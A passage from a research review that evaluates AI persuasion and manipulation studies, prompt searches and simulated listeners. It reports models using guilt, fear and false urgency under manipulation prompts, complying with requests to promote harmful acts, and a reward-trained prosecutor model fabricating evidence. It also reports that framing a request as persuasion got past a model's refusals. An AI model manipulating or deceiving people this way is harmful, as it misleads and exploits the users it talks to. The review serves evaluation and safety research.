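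Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree about attention, noting that exposure varies far more between pieces of online content than persuasiveness does. Their follow-up gives another reason for doubt. In September 2026, they recontacted participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment had a new bonus to give away, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

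A made-up example shows why holding people's attention matters. Suppose a campaign approaches 1,000 people, 20 of them have a full conversation, and the conversation moves those 20 by 10 pp. Averaged over everyone approached, opinion moves by 0.2 pp. A prompt that adds 2.3 pp to each conversation's effect raises this to about 0.25 pp, while a prompt that gets 40 people to stay raises it to 0.4 pp, though an opinion poll would detect none of these changes.

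The example also shows a weakness in Tadepalli's argument. The lack of evidence is a strong reason to doubt that mass persuasion is swinging elections by several points, but a much weaker reason to doubt that small groups are being persuaded effectively. Public data wouldn't show persuasion on that scale, and a campaign or government doing it would have reasons to keep quiet.

Another reply is that the attention problem may solve itself, since people already go to chatbots with questions. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes American candidates who monitor what chatbots tell voters about their races. One in the Denver area set up online profiles for himself and his opponents because the chatbots did not recognise the office they were running for. Such a campaign can influence what the model reads but can't write its system prompt. A persuasion prompt found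 by search would be more useful to the company that runs the chatbot, or to anyone who builds a service on the model.

Shopping is the clearest case in which a company has that control and a motive to use it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had designated a fifth of the books as sponsored without telling the participants. When the chatbots tried to persuade people, they were nearly three times as likely to choose a sponsored book. This was still an experiment, but the participants were using the chatbot to pick a book, so they were already paying attention to it.

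*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* goes further, arguing that people may become unable to avoid AI, which could reach them through their friends and most of the information they see. This forecast concerns more powerful systems, and the current lack of field evidence neither supports nor refutes it.

### Does this bear on capability or only on impact?

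What a model achieves in a paid conversation counts as capability, because someone can set up such a conversation. For the ability that the experiments measured, the dispute is therefore about impact. Even if most people in ordinary life would close the chat window after one message, the model would still be able to change the minds of those who keep reading. An evaluator can report a large effect in paid conversations and still expect little influence on the public.

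Whether a prompt works in other settings depends on whether persuasion includes getting people to listen. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, defines persuasion broadly to include capturing attention, building relationships and influencing whole populations. By that definition, current AI systems beat professionals in experiments but probably not in the real world, though Linch stresses how hard it is to know. The definition also makes keeping a reluctant person in a conversation part of the capability. Experiments that pay people to stay can't measure this skill, so a prompt search scored by such experiments can't find the prompts that are good at it.

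An evaluator could measure some of this in the laboratory by paying participants the same amount whether they talk for one minute or twenty, letting them leave for something more entertaining, and asking everyone for their opinion at the end, including those who left immediately. The score would then reflect both how well a prompt holds people's attention and how much it changes their minds. This might well change the ranking of the eight prompts, since a list of 37 facts is easier to walk away from than a good story.

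## Can prompts bring out manipulation as well as argument?

Most of the prompts compared so far asked a model to argue by citing evidence, telling stories or appealing to the listener's values. A few permitted made-up facts, but none told the model to frighten people or make them feel guilty. Someone misusing a model might well ask for that, so an evaluator needs to know whether a prompt can make a model do it, and whether it influences people more than argument does. Akbulut and colleagues looked for such manipulation in nine experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

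### Two prompts and a set of cards

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions. In the *manipulation* condition, the system prompt gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning the participant over to a policy, and told it to use specific manipulative cues. In the *goal-only* condition, the prompt gave the model a hidden goal without asking for the cues, and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. In the *cards* condition, participants turned over six information cards, which also favoured one side, instead of talking to an AI.

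After consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, the researchers chose eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging another group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attempts to make people doubt their own perception, and attempts to make them doubt the sources around them.

Each participant made a decision in one of three areas. In public policy, they considered a proposal such as letting American police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

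After at least five exchanges with the model, or after reading the cards, participants gave their view again. They then had two chances to act on it. One was a free action, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The other was to donate part of a bonus payment, invest it or spend it on a trial of the supplement.

### How often the model used the cues

A language model checked every reply in the policy conversations for manipulative cues and flagged at least one in 30.3% of replies in the manipulation condition and 8.8% in the goal-only condition. The most common cues were appeals to fear, disparagement of other groups and appeals to guilt. A prompt can therefore bring out manipulation, and a hidden goal is enough to produce some.

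These figures are shares of replies, and each conversation had at least five replies. If cues occurred independently, about 84% of five-reply conversations in the manipulation condition would contain at least one, compared with 37% in the goal-only condition. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both percentages.

The researchers also ran conversations with another language model playing the participant. Cue rates were 64.5% with the manipulation prompt, 22.3% with the goal alone, and 1.9% when the prompt asked the model only to help the simulated person decide. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the higher rates mostly to differences between real and simulated participants, but also mention that they could prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would read the replies. The 30.3% rate with real participants therefore comes from a prompt that had to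 be acceptable for use on people, and someone without that constraint could probably get a higher rate.

The judge was reliable only on easy cases. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by outside experts, but agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Experts' labels matched the judge's somewhat better than they matched laypeople's, but the agreement was still weak (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The large gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is more trustworthy than either number.

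A list of eight cues may also miss much of what a manipulative model does. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), an experiment with 233 people, sorted its agents' tactics into different categories. Guilt trips, urgency and gaslighting, which resemble three of DeepMind's cues, made up less than a tenth of the tactics recorded. The most common was "pleasure induction", at 29.8% in conversations about money and 45.8% in those about emotional problems. Charm and diverting the conversation were also common, and a judge looking for fear and guilt would probably miss most of the common tactics.

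### What happened to beliefs and decisions

Akbulut and colleagues counted how many people crossed a threshold, so their results can't be compared with the average opinion changes in earlier sections. A belief *flipped* if the participant started against the side the model or the cards favoured and crossed the midpoint of the scale. It *strengthened* if they started neutral or in favour and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. This table gives the percentage of eligible participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts.

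| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance:** belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health:** belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
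| Belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In policy and finance, both versions of the model were clearly better than the cards at changing beliefs. They also got more people to sign petitions and invest their bonus, but the differences in donations and requests for an adviser could be due to chance. The petition result may partly follow from the change in beliefs, because the researchers counted only signatures for the model's side, and the model had persuaded more people to take that side.

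Measuring what the instruction to manipulate added requires comparing the two AI conditions with each other. Doing better than the cards isn't evidence that manipulation works, because a conversation differs from six cards in many ways. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that in finance the conversation may simply have helped people engage with the details.

That instruction had a detectable effect on only three of the twelve outcomes. In finance, it strengthened more beliefs (49% against 42%). In health, it strengthened more beliefs (59% against 50%) and flipped more (55% against 41%). It had no detectable effect on any policy outcome, on flipped beliefs in finance, or on anything participants did in any of the three areas.

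In health, the goal-only model did worse than the cards, strengthening 50% of eligible beliefs compared with 58%. That difference was barely statistically significant. The model also flipped fewer beliefs, though that could be chance. The cards were unusually effective in health, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. Participants also rated the goal-only model as less knowledgeable in health than in policy (2.78 compared with 4.32 on a five-point scale) and more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safeguards on health topics kept it close to the information in its instructions.

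This suggests a less sinister explanation for the gains from the manipulation prompt in health. With that prompt, the model's knowledge rating rose from 2.78 to 3.32 and its helpfulness rating from 2.71 to 3.16. Perhaps the prompt worked mainly by getting the model to stop reciting its instructions, and the guilt and fear added little. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell from the data whether this explanation is right.

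### Why more cues did not reliably mean more change

In the policy domain, the manipulation prompt more than tripled the share of replies containing a manipulative cue, but people's beliefs and behaviour changed about as much as when the model was given only the goal. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates is a poor predictor of how well it succeeds, and that evaluators should measure the two separately.

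The practical advice is sound, but manipulation could still have a moderate effect. The manipulation prompt flipped policy beliefs about 3.5 percentage points more often than the goal-only prompt. With roughly 500 eligible people per condition, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the true gain could be close to 10 points. By the rough estimate above, 37% of people in the goal-only condition would also have encountered a cue, and 16% in the manipulation condition would have encountered none. If so, the effect of a cue on someone who encounters it could be about twice the difference between the conditions.

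The thresholds also make small differences harder to see. A participant who moved from 10 to 45 on the scale would count as unchanged, while one who moved from 49 to 51 would count as flipped.

The researchers also found that some individual cues were associated with more belief change and others with less, so a total count of cues combines tactics that seem to help with tactics that seem to hurt. These associations can't establish what each cue does, because the model chose when to use it. If the model used fear mostly when participants were resisting, fear would be associated with less belief change even if it helped a little. A cue could also look effective because the model used it on people who were already changing their minds. An experiment that assigned cues at random would avoid this problem.

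Manipulation might backfire because people may resent a guilt trip or become suspicious when a chatbot tells them to hurry. The 233-person experiment included a manipulative agent and a "strategy-enhanced" version of it. In one comparison, 28.9% of participants reported signs of influence from the enhanced agent and 13.2% from the original. The difference could be chance in so small a study, but it is consistent with heavier tactics being easier to notice.

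The DeepMind result doesn't show that honest argument works as well as manipulation, because Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as having transparent goals, and the goal-only model hid its goal. The two prompts also differed in more than the cues, since the researchers describe the ban on deception only for the goal-only condition. No condition used the information prompt. Comparing that prompt with the manipulation prompt would show whether a search for persuasive prompts is likely to end in manipulation.

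### Invented funds and different countries

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that an online study with no real harm does not closely match real life. The funds, supplements and charities were invented, because it would have been unethical to talk people into bad investments or harmful pills. No money was actually invested, although participants believed their bonus was at stake until the researchers explained at the end. Participants were unlikely to feel loyal to a fund they had just heard of, which may be one reason beliefs changed so easily in finance. The policy task used real controversies and had smaller effects.

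The experiments covered only text conversations between one person and one model. They did not test highly personalised manipulation, vulnerable people, or settings such as companionship and mental health, where a user may trust a chatbot for months.

Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to act on their views even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that results from one country hold in another.

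However, the researchers pooled all three conditions, including the cards, for these comparisons. If people in one country are more willing to donate or ask for advice regardless of what they have just read, the same differences would appear even if the AI affected people equally in every country. To show that manipulation works differently in India, the researchers would have to measure the gain over the cards within each country and then compare those gains.

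### Models that agree to try

The manipulation prompt could work only because Gemini 3 Pro followed it. Other models might have refused, particularly if the goal had been more harmful than selling a supplement. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, built the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval (APE) to measure how readily models comply with such requests. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A prompt tells the model to persuade a user of a statement, and GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out disbelieving it. GPT-4o also judges whether each reply attempts persuasion, and a smaller model checks for refusals.

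APE contains 600 statements, 100 for each of the six kinds of claim that Chang and colleagues also tested, from harmless facts to plainly harmful acts such as violence and human trafficking. Researchers could not ethically measure success on that last category by trying to persuade real people, so FAR.AI counts attempts instead. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) adds that an attempt that fails on one listener may still create doubt or affect a more vulnerable one.

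APE tests whether a model will promote a harmful aim, whereas DeepMind's cues concern the methods it uses. An attempt in APE can therefore be a calm, fair-minded argument for something terrible. A model could also use guilt for a harmless aim, such as getting someone to eat vegetables.

Every model tested in 2025 attempted persuasion on all the harmless statements, and most did so on controversial issues and conspiracy theories. The models differed most on plainly harmful acts. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported results for newer models. The table shows how often models attempted to promote a plainly harmful act in their first reply.

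| Model | Reported | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 30–35% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2025 | About 30% |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | 2025 | Near zero |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | 2026 | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 2026 | About 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2026 | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2026 | Near zero |

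GPT-4o refused every time Kowal and colleagues asked it directly for help with the same 100 harmful acts, but it complied in 59 cases when they asked it to persuade somebody else to commit them. An evaluator who tested only direct requests would have thought its safeguards were complete. Further training designed to defeat those safeguards removed almost all of the model's remaining refusals.

The newer results show that developers can bring these attempts close to zero, but that a newer model doesn't necessarily make fewer of them. Successive releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved very differently. After FAR.AI reported its findings to Google, attempts on some of the worst topics fell by about 50 percentage points, but Gemini 3 Pro then complied more than any of those releases. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence of what current models would do.

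Willingness also depends on the setup. Removing two sentences of framing and encouragement from the prompt lowered Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate to 75%. Letting the model reason for longer before answering had a much larger effect (see the table), but made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. In the 2025 tests, giving the model a role, such as online debater, changed the rates only slightly.

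Small differences between models deserve little attention, because the reported rates vary even for a single model. For GPT-4o, the 2025 paper gives rates of 59% and 64% for the whole harmful category, and the rates for its five subcategories average 69%. Rates also depend on the judge. Five models judging the same GPT-4o replies found attempts in 56% to 65% of them. The original judge agreed with human raters 84% of the time on a mixed sample that included difficult cases.

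Gemini 3 Pro's willingness doesn't show that it persuades people better than earlier models do. Kowal and colleagues note that Google's tests found it more inclined to manipulate than its predecessors, with no significant increase in success. The estimated odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were very wide. Kowal and colleagues consider a real increase the most likely explanation, and they may be right, but estimates this imprecise are also compatible with no change.

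### Which score should a search maximise?

A prompt search could score prompts by the number of manipulative cues, the rate of attempts, or the change in opinion. The easiest of these to measure is not the most informative. Suppose an evaluator wanted the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between DeepMind's two prompts. Detecting the difference in cues (30.3% versus 8.8%) would take about 50 replies per prompt, or somewhat more because replies in the same conversation resemble each other. For the difference in flipped policy beliefs, the evaluator would need about 3,200 initially opposed people per prompt.

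A prompt search that scores text by counting manipulative cues would probably find a prompt that makes the model as blatant as possible. The text would be full of appeals to fear and guilt, because each one raises the score whether or not it convinces anyone. This makes the search a poor way to find the prompt that changes the most minds. It could still show how manipulative a model's writing can become, which is worth knowing if one thinks manipulation wrongs people even when it fails.

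A search for willingness would favour prompts that the model doesn't refuse. It would also soon stop distinguishing between prompts, because once several produce an attempt every time, they all have the same score, however weak or strong the attempts are. Kowal and colleagues tried having the judge grade the strength of an attempt. GPT-4o was right 86% of the time when judging only whether there was an attempt, but 2% of the time on a 100-point scale.

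Searching for the prompts that change opinions most gets closest to what most evaluators want to know, but refusals can distort this search too. Suppose a model follows prompt A in 95% of conversations and shifts opinions by 8 percentage points when it does, while it follows prompt B in 60% of conversations and shifts opinions by 12 points when it does. If refusals shift no opinions, A averages 7.6 points and B averages 7.2, so the search picks A. Someone misusing the model could retry B until the model complied and get the full 12 points. For that threat, the evaluator should record how often each prompt fails and separately estimate its effect when it works. That estimate would be too high if the model complied mainly in cases where people were easier to persuade.

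The prompt that changes the most minds may contain few or many of DeepMind's cues. The evaluator can't tell which from the score, so they have to check the winning conversations for cues as well as for accuracy. To learn whether the manipulation helped change minds, the evaluator could then run a new experiment comparing the winning prompt with a version that forbids the manipulative tactics but keeps the same goal, facts and message length.

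## Can simulated people replace real ones in the search?

Scoring hundreds of prompts on people would take far too many conversations, so researchers often use a language model as the audience. The model either judges which side argued better or acts as a simulated persuadee, stating an opinion before and after the conversation. It costs little, answers in seconds, and can start with the same opinion for every prompt.

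Simulated people can replace real ones in the search if the prompts that work best on them also work best on real people. The simulation can be inaccurate in other ways. For example, if it overstates every prompt's effect by the same amount, the search will still pick the right prompt.

### Evolving debate prompts for a model judge

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete search of this kind. Two copies of a Qwen2.5 model read a short story and defend opposite answers to a question about it. A third copy reads the debate, but not the story, and picks an answer. The search looks for the best strategy prompt to give a debater:

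1. The researchers wrote 35 short prompts, five in each of seven families: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and inept persuasion.
2. The prompts competed in a tournament that paired those with similar records. Each prompt in a match argued for both the right and the wrong answer, and spoke both first and second.
3. The probabilities that the judge gave to the two answers decided each match, and the results determined the prompts' Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess.
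4. Within each family, the lower-rated half dropped out, and the model wrote replacements inspired by the survivors.
5. The cycle ran for 20 generations.

This is a *quality-diversity* search, which looks for the best prompt of each kind as well as the best overall. Each family evolved separately, so prompts from a strong family could not replace those from the others. For the inept family, which served as a control, the search dropped the best prompts and kept the worst. If its ratings had risen along with the others, something other than selection would have caused the rise.

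Under the Elo system, a prompt with rating R₁ should beat one with rating R₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

In a run with the smallest model and 100 questions, ratings rose quickly for about five generations and then more slowly. Rationality led for most of the run and passed 750 by generation 16, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. The inept family stayed below 300, as expected.

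Reedi and colleagues also had a model write the same number of prompts by imitating examples, without selection. Excluding the inept family, the average rating was 544 for the evolved prompts and 412 for the imitations. If the two sets of ratings are on the same scale, a typical evolved prompt would win about 68% of its debates against a typical imitation.

The prompts also grew much longer. In one run, the average rationality prompt went from about 10 words to more than 200. The extra length may not have raised ratings much, judging by five deceptive prompts from generation 15. One was a four-word prompt from the original list, rated 628. The other four were long and nearly identical, all telling the debater to claim great expertise, and were rated between 619 and 645.

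The search found prompts that its judge preferred, but this is weak evidence that they would persuade people. The judge was choosing between answers to a factual question and had no prior opinion to change. The debaters, judge and prompt writer were also all Qwen models, so the winning style may be one that those models favour. Reedi and colleagues mainly tested whether rewarding persuasion produces strategies that hold up better on new questions than rewarding correct answers does. It did in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions, but no people judged the debates.

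### Training persuaders on simulated listeners

Researchers can also use simulated listeners to train the persuader. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases this training on Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out in 2011. In this theory, a sender wants a listener to take some action and can influence them only by committing in advance to a rule for what information to reveal. The listener knows the rule, updates their beliefs correctly, and acts in their own interest.

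In the standard example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor who reveals nothing wins no convictions, and one who reveals everything wins 30%. Now suppose the prosecutor commits to a test that comes back positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The test is positive for 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60%. The judge's belief in guilt is 50% after a positive test and zero after a negative one, so its average is still the original 30%:

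0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

This balance holds for any rational listener. Partial disclosure can win more convictions than full disclosure or silence, but it can't raise the judge's average belief in the defendant's guilt.

Cheng and You took claims from collections of human debates and had one model try to change another's stance, measured on a seven-point scale. They trained the persuader, a Llama model with three billion parameters, using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward was the change in the listener's stance, and the listener during training was always the same larger Llama model.

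Over three rounds of conversation, the small model's average gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. With a Mistral listener not used in training, the gain rose from 1.34 to between 1.58 and 1.67, depending on the training algorithm. With a Qwen listener, it rose only from 0.80 to about 0.87. The persuader had therefore learned something more general than one listener's quirks, although three language models may share quirks.

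The choice of listener mattered much more than the training. Before training, the persuader moved Mistral 1.13 points more than it moved Llama, while training increased Llama's shift by only 0.17 points. The largest model tested, DeepSeek-R1, moved Mistral by 1.81 points on average. Such a large average shift in one direction suggests these listeners were not rational in the theory's sense.

In one check, Cheng and You asked 45 participants to read 149 transcripts and rate how the simulated listener had changed its stance. The changes mostly looked reasonable to them, but the participants might have reacted quite differently if someone had tried to persuade them.

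Training can also aim to make a model choose its own strategy. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models tried to convince listeners of false facts, for example that a writer who had worked in Munich had instead worked in Paris. The researchers tested 11 psychological strategies, with each model playing both persuader and listener. The table gives the share of facts on which some of these strategies succeeded.

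| Strategy | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Falcon 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 29% | 44% | 68% |
| Fluency | 41% | 53% | 76% |
| Scarcity | 42% | 46% | 69% |
| Repetition | 26% | 55% | 73% |
| Flattery | 21% | 34% | 66% |

Repetition was the best strategy for Qwen, but for Llama it was worse than no strategy. A search using Llama would therefore discard a prompt that a search using Qwen would select. Some of this difference may come from the persuaders, because each model played both the persuader and the simulated person.

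Ju and colleagues then used preference optimisation to train the three models to favour messages that had convinced the listener. The fairest test of whether the models learned to choose a strategy is their performance when the prompt named none. On that test, Llama gained 1.3 percentage points and Falcon 1.6, while Qwen lost 3.6. With 1,919 test facts, the two gains could easily be due to chance. Llama's choice of strategy also hardly changed, with 71% of its messages relying on the quality of its arguments before training and 67% afterwards. Ju and colleagues call the improvement significant in their abstract, but these results give little evidence that the models learned to choose well.

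### When only the outcome counts

A persuader that is rewarded only for changing a listener's belief has no reason to avoid dishonest methods. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), released in October, used records of 1,221 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey to measure how dishonest such a persuader becomes. One model played the prosecutor, and another played a juror who reported the probability of convicting after each of three messages. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so a judge model could check whether the prosecutor had made anything up.

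The researchers trained two small Qwen models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for how much they changed the juror's belief, with a small bonus for correct formatting. A stubborn juror started with a 10% probability of convicting. The smaller model raised this probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 points after 100 training steps, close to the maximum of 90.

Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutor also distorted real evidence more often and used more coercive language, such as urging the juror to change their belief. The number of different misaligned strategies per trial rose by more than 25%. Fabrication rose less with a neutral juror, who started at 50%. The trained models also fabricated more claims when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained for.

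Wei and colleagues looked for the reason in 8,800 trial conversations. After they adjusted for the case and the setup, misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with conviction. Some honest strategies, including logical argument, were also associated with conviction. The reward did not depend on whether a strategy was honest, so training could favour whichever strategies were easiest to find.

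Not all of the fabrication was deliberate. When asked whether their own invented claims were true, the models accepted more of them as training went on, even though the later inventions were easier to spot. They also accepted more when the question came in the middle of the trial than when it came on its own.

The researchers tried several remedies:

- **Instructions and clean examples.** Defining the acceptable and unacceptable strategies in the prompt reduced misaligned strategies by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Training on honest conversations first reduced them further, by up to 45%. Most of this benefit disappeared once the models began training for persuasion alone.
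- **A penalty.** Subtracting points for each misaligned strategy reduced them by 57% and 55%. Adding clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini made the reductions 72% and 61%. The models still became more persuasive, by 26% to 49%, but gained less than they did without the penalty. The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion.
- **Training to spot fabrication.** The models became nearly perfect at recognising invented claims and continued to use about as many misaligned strategies.

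The same model judged the strategies during training and in the final test, so some of the improvement in the penalty results may come from prosecutors learning to avoid wording that this judge flags.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so these numbers don't predict what a prompt search would do. But a search that scores prompts only by the juror's belief would reward fabrication in the same way, and the instructions alone would be a weak safeguard. Real jurors might not reward it as much, since accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal changes of opinion in the experiments with expert persuaders.

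### Do simulated people react like real ones?

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tests ranking most directly. The researchers asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, participants read three Reddit comments, gave their view again, and ranked the comments by how convincing they found them. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each participant from their starting view, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores.

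For five of the six models, the researchers found no systematic difference between the simulated and real final views. Errors for individuals were larger, at 0.64 to 0.90 of a point on a five-point scale, but they cancelled out in the average. The simulated people also changed their minds more often than real people, but by smaller amounts.

The models could not predict which comments people would find convincing. The average correlation between simulated and real rankings was between −0.04 and 0.02, which is almost no relationship. This is a problem for a prompt search, which depends on this kind of ranking. However, people also disagreed with each other, and if they had no shared preferences, even a perfect model of the average person would score near zero. To find the highest score a model could be expected to reach, the researchers would have to test how well half of the participants'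 rankings predicted the other half's.

Simulated people also reacted to details that made little difference to real ones. Some participants saw a statement supporting basic income, and others saw its opposite. Among real participants, support fell by similar amounts in both groups, 0.43 and 0.36 points. In Gemini 3 Flash's simulations, it fell by 0.54 points under the supportive wording and 0.05 under the opposing one. Such a reaction to wording could easily look like persuasive force in a search.

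None of the models reproduced participants' final views without being given their real starting views. Adding demographic and personality details, such as age and job, did not reliably help, so researchers would still need to ask real people what they think first.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with people spending their own money. It uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in 374 of these conversations, Chen gave a model the conversation so far and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model then placed the real and simulated messages on a five-stage scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

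After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 5% and 4%. Because the error is much larger after a pitch, it doesn't cancel out when prompts are compared, and a search using these simulated customers would overrate prompts that pitch hard.

Chen's main claim is that simulators fail specifically on people who end up not buying, placing them 0.40 of a stage too close to a purchase, compared with 0.09 for buyers. This comparison is less convincing because sorting customers by final outcome partly sorts them by the reply the simulator had to predict. For example, a customer who replies "busy" is more likely to end up not buying. Even a perfect simulator that gave each reply as often as real customers do at that point would look too eager for non-buyers and too reluctant for buyers.

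This matters most for the simulator with Chen's instruction that it could be bored or impatient. It was 0.10 of a stage too eager for non-buyers and 0.19 too reluctant for buyers. Because 28% of the customers were buyers, the two errors almost cancel, leaving an average error of about 0.02 of a stage. Chen takes the two errors as proof that the problem had only moved, but the instruction may have worked better than that. All of these results come from one company, and models produced the labels.

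*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examines how people react to disagreement by comparing users' replies in real chatbot conversations with simulated replies. In each conversation, the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. The table shows how often real and simulated users disputed what the assistant had said or insisted on their own position.

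| Who replied | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real users objected more when the assistant disagreed with them. Luna, the main simulator, objected equally often whether the assistant disagreed or agreed, and mostly when a judge model rated the assistant's position as wrong. When the assistant endorsed its view, Luna objected 58% of the time if the position was wrong and 16% if it was right, compared with 12% and 7% for real users. Sometimes it corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. Its insensitivity to disagreement may be somewhat exaggerated, because it often restated its request after a challenge, and about half of those restatements were really insistence.

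The other simulators reacted to disagreement more like real users, although Opus objected about twice as often as they did. The Claude results come from only about 200 conversations. Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its overall rate of objecting closer to people's but did not make it respond to disagreement. A simulator like Luna would probably penalise false claims that real listeners accept, so it could make a deceptive prompt look harmless.

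Simulated users also seem too cooperative in studies of agent tasks, where an AI has to do something for a user, such as change a booking. According to Chen, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people playing customers and found that the simulators were too cooperative and lacked realistic frustration, which made the agents look more successful. Those people were acting out assigned goals, so the study can't show how anyone resists an attempt to change their mind. The persuader may also behave differently with a simulated audience, as Gemini 3 Pro did in DeepMind's manipulation study.

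### Exploited simulators and discarded prompts

Because of these differences, a search may select a prompt that exploits the simulator, for example by repeating a claim until the model accepts it or by pitching to simulated customers who never leave. The search may also discard a prompt that would persuade real people, because the simulator reacts too weakly to it.

A rough calculation shows how much this could hurt the search. The average effects of the eight prompts in the 2025 experiments had a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. Suppose a search has 100 prompts whose effects follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation. The table shows the results for different correlations between the simulated scores and the prompts' true effects on people.

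| Correlation | Winner's true advantage over the average prompt | Chance that the best prompt reaches the simulated top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 pp | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 pp | About 50% |
| 1 | 3.0 pp | 100% |

For comparison, a perfectly accurate test of only eight such prompts would pick one about 1.7 percentage points better than average. A mediocre simulator that can screen 100 prompts is therefore nearly as useful as a very good test of eight, which is a good reason to use a simulator. But the mediocre simulator would discard the best prompt about half the time, and even a useless simulator would rank some prompt first.

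The calculation is too optimistic for a search that keeps rewriting its best prompts. A simulator might rank ordinary prompts fairly well and still have a few weaknesses that no ordinary prompt exploits. Each round of rewriting moves the search towards those weaknesses, because exploiting them raises the score. The correlation may therefore be much lower for the final prompts than for the starting ones, on which it was measured.

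A confirmation sample would show whether a winning prompt works only on the simulator, but it would not find good prompts that the simulator rejected. The evaluators also need to test a random selection of the discarded prompts on people. Testing ten finalists and ten discarded prompts with 1,200 conversations each would take 24,000 conversations, compared with 120,000 for all 100 prompts. The results would also show how well simulated scores predict human ones. If the discarded prompts do as well as the finalists, choosing prompts with the simulator was no better than choosing them at random.

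A cheaper first check is to test simulated persuadees on the eight prompts from the 2025 experiments, whose effects on people are already known. A good simulated persuadee should rank the information prompt first and deep canvassing last. Passing would be only weak evidence, since the published results may be in a newer model's training data, but failing would be a good reason not to use that simulated persuadee.

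Hackenburg and colleagues tested their reward model on people whose opinions they were trying to change, but none of these four projects reports doing so with its winning prompts or trained persuaders.

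## How would an evaluator know what the search has missed?

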